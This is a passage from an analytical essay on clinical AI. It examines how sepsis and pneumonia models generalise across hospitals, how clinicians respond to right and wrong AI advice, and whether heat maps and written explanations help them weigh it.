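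Wong, Currey and colleagues think the mix of patients explains part of this. Michigan's hospital takes complicated referrals, and sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival. The same effect appears within a single health system. At Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 over 198,494 encounters, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and it's fairly easy to give those patients lower scores than seriously ill ones. A doctor on a ward needs the lower figure because she has to choose among seriously ill patients.

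The overall figure also depended on the definition of sepsis. Using the same scores for the same patients, Dutta and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three common definitions. If two hospitals report different accuracy for the same system, the reason may be that they define sepsis differently.

### When good care makes a patient look safe

In the pneumonia case that London discusses, a large American project in the mid-1990s tested whether machine learning could predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one set of records, neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

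The researchers had found the warning in another, less accurate model, which produced rules that people could read. Asthma patients usually received intensive care, so this model had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death.

The researchers could have repaired this fault, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with it. For instance, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

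In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the records of 14,199 of these patients, about 11% of whom had died. Their model adds up a separate score for each fact about the patient and for a few pairs of facts, so a reader can see every score as a graph. Its AUROC was 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a less readable method called random forests (0.846), so readability did not reduce accuracy in this case. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive treatment explained these effects too, but said that someone would have to investigate before removing them from the model. The graphs show correlations, so they can't explain why a condition lowers the predicted risk.

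They also found a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training records for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. The records showed a zero for a kidney blood test when nobody had done it, and the model gave those patients a lower risk. Doctors had probably skipped the test when a patient looked well. In a hospital that tests everyone, this clue disappears. Even where the clue works, it can mislead a doctor who skips the test because her patient looks well and then takes the low score as independent reassurance.

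Such patterns don't lower a model's score on ordinary accuracy tests. Correcting the asthma score would probably have made the model slightly less accurate on the old records. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it for treatment decisions.

### Changes over time and smaller groups

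A hospital's own measurement of an algorithm's accuracy can also go out of date. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, mention two possible causes, changes in the hospital's patient population and changes in its equipment, such as a scanner software update.

An alert can also change the records that researchers use to check it. The definition of sepsis in the four-system study requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts her to order them, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this but note that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new model was introduced, and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by hiding the model's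 scores from clinicians during its test. The model's accuracy didn't drift, although the test lasted less than six months.

The same two studies looked for weaker performance in particular groups. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with different sepsis rates. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. These results are reassuring, but the AUROC only measures how well a model ranks patients within a group, so a single cut-off could still miss more cases in one group than in another.

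A model's accuracy is harder to check in small groups of patients. Dutta and colleagues had only 36 sepsis cases among patients they classed as multiracial or other. If a model caught 60% of 36 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 44% to 76%.

### What clearance tells a hospital

Most AI devices come with much less evidence than the sepsis models now have. Windecker and colleagues examined 903 devices, about 97% of which reached the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires makers to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The public files include a report of a clinical performance study for 56% of the devices and a statement that there was none for 24%. Only 176 files with a study included a specificity, so a doctor could calculate a likelihood ratio for at most a fifth of all the devices. Of the 505 devices with a study, 29% had results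 by sex and 23% by age.

Published research only partly fills the gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a 2026 review of radiology products, found 545 validation studies, of which 77 gave both the number of patients in a demographic group and the product's results for that group. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to registered trials. They found most of the trials through links in FDA documents, so they may have missed some, but most devices would still have no registered trial even if the true number were several times higher.

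Some evidence suggests that untested devices fail more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, and that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the difference became much less certain after they adjusted for other device features. Recalls are also a rough measure of an algorithm's quality, since products that included hardware had a recall rate of 12%, against 2% for software alone.

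Hospitals can't rely on safety reports to learn of problems. Ren and colleagues searched an American database and notices from 18 European countries, and found no report of a problem for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had a plan for software updates agreed in advance with the regulator.

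### What inspection and local testing would catch

The Michigan researchers found the weakness in Epic's first model by testing it, without needing to read its formula. Testing would probably not have exposed the flaw in the pneumonia network, which was noticed only through a readable model. If another hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care, even a silent trial there would have confirmed the network's prediction.

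The warning came from a different model than the one the researchers had hoped to use, though. A developer can fit a readable model to the same data and use it to check an opaque one. This requires access to the training data, and the readable model may miss a pattern the network has learned, the risk that worried the researchers in the 1990s.

Inspection does little about the other failures, because a formula doesn't show how complicated a hospital's patients are or when the hospital will replace its scanner. Only periodic local tests can measure the effect of such differences. But inspection can help with rare groups, such as the patients on beta-blockers in Ibrahim and Hudson's case, if a hospital has seen too few of them to measure an error rate.

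Local testing is difficult for a small hospital because it requires many patients. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital needs about 5,000 patients to collect 100 cases. Even with 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% would be compatible with a true value of roughly 50% to 70%.

Critics of opaque systems are therefore right that a published figure can be a poor guide for a particular hospital, but the same is true of readable systems. Researchers also explained much of the variation in the sepsis models by examining the patients and the labels, without looking inside the models. The output of any system deserves little weight if nobody has tested the system on similar patients. An extra limit on opaque systems is easiest to justify in cases like the pneumonia project, where past treatment shaped the predicted outcome and the hospital would use the prediction to change that treatment.

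### Systems that decline to answer

Developers can program a system to give no answer when its confidence is low. In the first hospital of the cough case, the system makes 100 errors per 1,000 patients. Suppose it gives no answer for 200 of them, and that 60 of the errors would have been in this group. It now makes 40 errors in 800 answers, so its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. But doctors still have to diagnose the other 200 patients, who are likely to be the hard cases. If the doctors get 60 of them wrong, the total is still 100 errors.

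The system also has to report high uncertainty for the patients it is likely to get wrong. A network trained on adults might detect that a child's scan is unlike anything in its training data. The pneumonia network probably would not have abstained on patients with asthma, because the records supported its low risk estimate. Caruana and colleagues found that their model was uncertain about patients over 95, of whom there were very few. A rule based on that kind of uncertainty would withhold predictions for the very old but could still rate asthma patients as low risk.

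Epic's second sepsis model has a crude form of abstention. The company advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. In Michigan, where the share was 30%, the model detected 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all patients with sepsis. An alert can't be expected to give much advance warning for people who are already septic when they arrive, but a hospital that looks only at the 60% will overestimate how many patients the alert can help. Developers should therefore report how often a system gives no usable answer, and for which patients, alongside its accuracy.

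## Whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad

American and European rules both let clinicians review a system's output and reject it. This protects patients only if the outputs they reject are mostly wrong ones.

### Four outcomes behind one accuracy figure

A clinician responds well to advice by following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called automation bias, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance.

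Suppose a system is right about 900 of every 1,000 patients. At one clinic the doctors always follow it, so they are also right 900 times and catch none of its mistakes. At another clinic the doctors correct 60 of its 100 mistakes but overrule 60 of its 900 right answers, so they too are right 900 times. Both clinics would report an accuracy of 90%, but the second could reach 96% if its doctors still corrected the same 60 mistakes and stopped overruling the system's right answers.

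Researchers also need to know what the clinician thought before she saw the advice. Otherwise they can't tell whether wrong advice misled her or she would have made the same mistake alone.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a language model that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

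Physicians who were initially wrong ended up with the right answer 64.3% of the time when CORA was right, and those who were initially right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when CORA was wrong. So these physicians distinguished good advice from bad, but in both situations they ended up wrong about a third of the time.

Physicians who thought that at least one cited source supported a wrong answer gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the wrong answer.

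### Deliberately flawed advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomised trial of how doctors respond to errors planted in AI advice. All 44 participants worked in Pakistan and had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Half got the model's ordinary advice, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

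According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors offered flawed advice on three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered only sound advice scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reported that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

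The trial shows that training did not make doctors immune to bad advice, but it can't show how many of them the advice misled. The comparison group had sound advice on all six cases, so the 14-point difference combines two effects. Some doctors may have abandoned a correct diagnosis because of a planted error, while others may have been unable to solve the case without the sound advice that the comparison group received. A third group working without the model would have separated these effects.

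A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a way to make doctors more selective. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI use assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time both groups received flawed advice in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

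The overall score doesn't show whether physicians rejected more flawed advice, accepted more sound advice, or both. The traffic light helps only if the other models detect the error. They may detect errors typical of language models less easily than errors a researcher has inserted, because they could make the typical errors themselves.

The largest effect comes from an older experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI is changing clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

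### The same mistake with different denominators

In two recent pathology studies, the errors were the systems' own rather than planted by researchers. The reported rates of harm look very different from those in the mammogram experiment, partly because the researchers used different denominators.

Rosbach and colleagues had pathology experts estimate tumour-cell percentages with and without a system's help. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of the 25% needed for direct sequencing. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the system to the wrong side. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone followed it to the correct side. The estimates became more accurate on average, but the system's influence was slightly harmful on what matters to the laboratory, which is whether a sample has enough tumour cells to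 sequence.

Time pressure did not change how often this happened, with 19 such switches among the 280 hurried estimates and 19 among the 280 unhurried ones. The mistakes were bigger under the ten-second countdown, averaging 28 percentage points from the true value compared with 19 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Some of the 38 switches may also reflect ordinary variation between two readings.

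Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a far lower rate in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without an AI label, in random order and at least four weeks apart, giving 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 83.2% without the label and 91.7% with it. Pathologists who were right without the label adopted a wrong one in only 12 pairs (0.2%).

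This figure is low mainly because a pathologist could switch to a wrong label only in the 120 readings where the AI's label was wrong. The 12 switches are 10% of those readings. Even 10% understates how persuasive the wrong labels were, because in at least 81 of the 120 readings the pathologist had also been wrong without AI and so had no right answer to give up. She had been right in at most 39, and she gave up the right answer in at least 31% of those.

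The same calculation is possible for the physicians who used CORA. Their answers imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. Physicians had been right alone in 48 of the 92 and changed to a wrong answer in 17. (The other six right answers they abandoned were ones that CORA had confirmed.)

| Study | Right answers lost after wrong advice | Share of all readings | Share of readings with wrong advice | Share where the clinician was right alone |
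|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 12 | 0.2% | 10% | at least 31% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 17 | 2.3% | 18% | 35% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 38 | 7% | not reported | not reported |

On the strictest measure, the lung pathologists and the skin doctors look fairly similar, although both figures rest on fewer than 50 readings. Their overall rates differ tenfold largely because the two groups received wrong advice at different rates. A hospital whose pathologists resemble those in the lung trial therefore can't assume that its harm rate will also be 0.2%. If its labels were wrong in 10% of readings and its pathologists responded in the same way, harm would rise to about 1%.

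Other design differences also matter. In the mammogram experiment, the initial run of correct ratings probably made the later errors more convincing. The planted errors in the trials of language models were meant to be clinically serious, whereas a system's natural mistakes may occur in cases that also confuse doctors. Experience also seems to help, as more experienced experts relied less on the tumour-cell estimates. So did those who had been more confident in their own first estimates.

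### Whether the clinician or the system goes first

Kempt and Nagel, who treat AI as a second opinion, suggested that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the system's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4, which compared its analysis with theirs and criticised each proposed diagnosis.

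Doctors who saw the system's opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own opinion first scored 75% before they saw the system's and 82% afterwards. The overall difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score closest to treatment, doctors who saw the system's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

Because doctors committed to an answer before consulting the system, the researchers could see whose answers got worse. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after consultation in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%), 11 of them by one point out of four. Nobody had planted errors in the advice, so these figures measure the net effect of ordinary advice from a fairly accurate model and provide little evidence of how doctors respond when it is wrong.

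The trial also exposed a problem with asking the doctor to go first. The system received her answers along with the case, and they appear to have influenced it despite its instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the system's list 48% of the time when it had seen her answers, and 3% when it had not. The doctor may take this repetition as independent confirmation. A hospital could avoid this by having the system analyse the case before it receives her answers, and showing her the result only after she has given them.

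### Good advice that clinicians reject

In several of these studies, doctors made more mistakes by rejecting the AI's right answers than by accepting its wrong ones. Warnings about AI in medicine, however, are mostly about doctors trusting it too much.

In the lung pathology trial, the AI label was right in 97.7% of readings, but pathologists who could see it were right in only 91.7%. In roughly 350 readings, a pathologist gave a wrong diagnosis with the right one on the screen. This happened almost 30 times as often as a pathologist switching from a right diagnosis to a wrong label. By the trial's own numbers, patients had more to gain from pathologists trusting the label more than from reducing automation bias, the risk Guo and colleagues concentrate on.

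The physicians who used CORA show the same pattern less strongly. They failed to adopt CORA's right answer 61 times when their own was wrong, and 31 times they kept a right answer that CORA contradicted. In the tumour-cell experiment, Rosbach and colleagues also observed that experts seemed reluctant to accept estimates that contradicted their own, whether or not the system was correct.

Economists had already studied this reluctance among radiologists. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an algorithm's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The algorithm was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet on average their assessments improved only when they saw the clinical history, not when they saw the predictions. The predictions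 improved assessments when the algorithm was confident but worsened them when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with those that Bayes' rule would have produced, and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the algorithm's information too little weight relative to their own, which leads a radiologist to revise her estimate too little when the algorithm's differs from it. They also treated the algorithm's information as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. This second mistake makes a radiologist too confident when the two agree, so simply telling her to trust the algorithm more would correct the first mistake but make the second worse.

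Physicians showed similar resistance in early trials of language models. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have disbelieved good advice, but others may never have obtained it, because they had to write their own questions and about a third had never used such a tool. In a trial by Everett and colleagues that used the same cases and scoring, doctors gained more from a system that presented its analysis in a fixed format. Only 8% of these doctors were new to generative AI, so prior experience could also explain part of the improvement. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark study that also reviews such trials, warns that bias in their design and selective publication remain substantial risks.

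A doctor can be right to reject advice that turns out to be correct, because she has to decide before she knows the answer. If a system is often wrong about patients like hers, she should sometimes overrule it, even though some of her objections will prove mistaken. Rejection becomes a problem when it depends more on the doctor's confidence in herself than on the system's record. The confident tumour-cell experts may have had good reason to reject the advice, but nobody had told them how often they or the system had been right on similar images.

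### Skill after months with a system

A clinician can correct a system only if she can still do the task herself. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found signs that this ability may fade. They studied four Polish centres that introduced a system to highlight possible polyps on live colonoscopy video. The centres then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

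The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% of 648 patients. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

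One explanation is that doctors had come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, counting those done with and without AI. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

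Another reason for doubt is that doctors found an adenoma in about 25% of the patients they examined with AI, which is also below the rate before the system arrived. Since such systems usually raise detection, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or conditions at the centres may have worsened for everyone. Neither explanation rules out a loss of skill. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to study similar centres that had not adopted the system, or assign doctors at random to work with or without it for several months.

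If the effect is real, it would matter most when the system misses something. A doctor who waits for the highlighting will overlook more of the polyps the system fails to mark, and she will be less able to take over if it breaks down. The study covered one task over three months, so it can't show whether skill keeps declining, levels off or returns with practice. It also doesn't show that doctors get worse at judging written recommendations, which is a different skill.

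### Leaving the decision with the clinician

Many guidelines require that the clinician always make the final decision. The physicians who used CORA were right in 70.8% of decisions on their own and 82.6% with its advice, but they would have been right in 87.5% if they had accepted every answer it gave. When they overrode CORA, they corrected some of its errors but more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The same is true of the lung pathologists, who could have reached 97.7% by accepting every label.

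The conditions of these comparisons favour the systems. The skin doctors answered exam questions with no patient to examine, so they couldn't use evidence that the system lacked. Chanda and colleagues tested CORA, with the same underlying language model, on newly published cases that it had to answer in its own words, and it was right only 62% of the time. A clinician's veto is worth more when the system is less accurate or she knows more. Researchers have begun to study this with real patients, including in clinics in Kenya and Nigeria.

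How often a doctor must be right for her review to improve on automatic acceptance depends on how she responds when the system disagrees with her. If she responds like the physicians in the CORA study, she must be right in more than about 36% of the disagreements in which either she or the system is right. The physicians in the study were right in 22%. A hospital could measure this figure by recording the doctor's first answer, the system's output, her final decision and the eventual diagnosis. It would then know on which tasks her veto protects patients and on which it mostly discards good advice.

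Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists correct their mistakes in using predictions, it is usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the algorithm than to both. This follows if accuracy is the only aim, but a hospital may also want a clinician to decide because somebody has to answer to the patient, or because the patient's wishes affect the choice of treatment. Neither reason requires the clinician to overrule a reliable estimate of the probability of disease.

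The lung readings also suggest that clinicians and AI often make the same errors, which Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement would miss. In most of the readings with a wrong label, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. To catch such errors, a hospital has to check some of the cases in which the clinician and the algorithm agree.

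## Whether explanations help clinicians weigh the advice

An explanation could help clinicians accept more of a system's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, but only if the explanation tends to look worse when the system is wrong.

Suppose a system is wrong about 10 of every 100 patients, and a doctor rejects any output whose explanation seems implausible to her. If she rejects 5 of the 10 wrong outputs and 3 of the 90 right ones, she is 15 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one (a likelihood ratio of 15). Regulators would then have a good reason to require explanations. If she instead finds a fifth of the explanations implausible in each group, she rejects 2 wrong outputs and 18 right ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so she does no better than if she rejected a fifth of the outputs at random.

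### From an X-ray to a heat map

The usual explanation for an image-reading system is a heat map, a coloured layer that marks the areas of the picture that most raised the score for a diagnosis. One common method, Grad-CAM, uses grids that a neural network calculates partway between the image and the output. Each grid records how strongly one visual pattern appears in each part of the image. A network may have hundreds of these grids, each perhaps 7 squares by 7, and few of the patterns have a medical name. To make the map, a program

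1. takes a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, and works out how much its score would rise if the values in each grid rose slightly;
2. gives each grid a weight equal to the average of these effects, which is negative if the pattern counts against pneumonia;
3. multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results square by square, and replaces negative totals with zero;
4. stretches the combined grid to the size of the X-ray and colours the highest totals red.

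Suppose one pattern in the square over the base of the right lung has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and another has a strength of 2 and a weight of −0.25. The total is 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5, and the square turns red if no other square has a total as high. The clinician treating the woman with the cough sees a red patch over a shadow and may conclude that the network detected an infection. But the total doesn't show which patterns contributed to it. The network may have responded to the shadow, an old scar beside it or the edge of a rib, and the grid is too coarse to separate them.

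The map also doesn't show how the network used the area it highlights. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a picture of a dog for which the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Maps for pneumonia and heart failure could likewise cover the same part of a lung. A doctor would learn from either map where to look again, but would get little help in choosing between the two diagnoses.

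### Explanations from a second model

Some post-hoc explanations come from a second, simpler model that developers fit to the black box's outputs. This second model can reproduce the outputs well and still rely on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it doesn't need a second model to explain it.

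A language model can write reasons in fluent medical prose, which makes it harder to notice when they don't reflect how the diagnosis was reached. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had one network classify photographs of skin and a separate language model, GPT-4V, write the reasons. When the network labelled a harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V cited a mismatch between the two halves of the mole. The explanation sounded like a dermatologist's, but it could not show how the network had reached its answer, because a different system wrote it.

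A language model's written reasons for its own diagnosis can also mislead. If the model writes the reasons first, they can influence the diagnosis, but they may omit other factors that influenced it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges research in which such explanations did not match the model's decision.

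### Whether to explain black boxes or avoid them

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that post-hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how a black box works. Changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation, for reasons that even experts may not understand. After a mistake, an investigator who relies on the explanation may look for the cause in the wrong place. Requiring explanations could also reduce accuracy, because developers would have to avoid models that are hard to approximate. Babic and colleagues want regulators to emphasize clinical trials more, at least for higher-risk devices. They make an exception for rationing, such as choosing who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, where they would prefer an interpretable model even if it were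 somewhat less accurate.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) give a similar warning in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They think that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to build trust, provide transparency or reduce bias as people hope. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) revisit such criticisms and defend a role for explanations.

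Rudin rejects explaining black-box models altogether. She argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the original model, so nobody would need the black box. If an imperfect explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, she thinks doctors can trust neither the explanation nor the model. That standard is too strict, since doctors often use tests that are wrong a tenth of the time. An imperfect explanation can still be useful if it looks implausible much more often when the model's output is wrong than when it is right.

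Rudin recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been generated. She says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that requires a complete black box.

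Babic and colleagues accept this for simple patient records but expect a loss of accuracy with images and genetic sequences. Rudin replies that developers can build some interpretability into image-reading networks without losing accuracy. A hospital can settle the question for a particular task by comparing the available products on the same patients. It is more likely to find a good interpretable model for predicting sepsis from blood tests than for reading scans.

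### Jabbour's experiment with biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a faulty model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states assessed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

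The clinicians assessed two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions. A ninth case, according to The Hospitalist, came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI cases used a standard model, and the other three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

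| Condition | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 73.0% |
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have undone less than two thirds of the damage. The test was fairly favourable to heat maps, because the maps pointed to the flaw. Clinicians still had to interpret the highlighted areas and recognise them as a bad basis for the diagnosis. Lim and colleagues think training could make this easier.

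*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop while arguing that developers should verify systems instead of explaining them. The experiment gives that argument only limited support. Heat maps failed to prevent most of the harm, but the drop was no smaller without them.

### Trials of written reasons and displayed probabilities

Jabbour and colleagues tested only explanations of images. Written reasons might work better, because a doctor can check them against what she knows. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student answered 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, dividing 100 points among the drugs before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice was right 73% of the time. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice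 came with reasons, and whether it named one drug or gave probabilities for two.

Giving students reasons for the advice raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The reasons also made students revise their beliefs more after wrong advice than after right advice, the opposite of what a safeguard should do. Since most of the advice was right, the reasons produced a net gain of 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same, reasons would improve average accuracy with any system that was right more than about 44% of the time, by making students follow the system more without helping them spot its errors.

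When the advice was wrong, adding reasons lowered accuracy even if the students also saw probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. The drop was 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points with a single recommendation. These figures measure the effect of adding reasons, so they don't show that probabilities do harm on their own. Khanna and colleagues propose giving reasons only when the system is confident, or mainly to less competent users. The first proposal works only if the system's confidence reliably indicates whether it is right. The traffic lights in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* did raise physicians' scores, but they used ratings from other models.

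Experienced doctors may be harder to mislead than students. Xu and colleagues compared plain AI predictions with predictions explained by a heat map, a set of similar images, or written reasons. Among 623 people without medical training, written reasons raised accuracy the most when the AI was right (13.4 points, against 8.6 for a plain prediction) and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong (21.1 points, against 14.6). Wrong predictions hardly affected the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians, whatever explanation they saw.

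The result for physicians is less reassuring than it looks, because they put the correct skin disease first only 11.5% of the time when working alone and so had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Xu and colleagues also found fewer "deferential" participants among physicians than among medical students, but they classed anyone who was right only when the AI was right as deferential. That could include a student who ignored the AI but knew little dermatology. Physicians gained most from the plain prediction and least from written reasons, though chance could explain the difference.

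Spitzer and colleagues report the most favorable result for written explanations. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases either without help or with GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without help and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors.

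Their own figures give little support for that explanation. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its advice more accurate (80%, against 75% for the plain answers). After a statistical adjustment for this, the reasoning still had an advantage, but it was no longer significant on the cases where every form of advice was equally right or wrong. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses in 30% of cases, about as often as those who saw the plain answer (25% to 31%). Those who saw the list did worse, following a wrong first suggestion in at least 63% of cases, perhaps because five named options discouraged them from thinking of a sixth.

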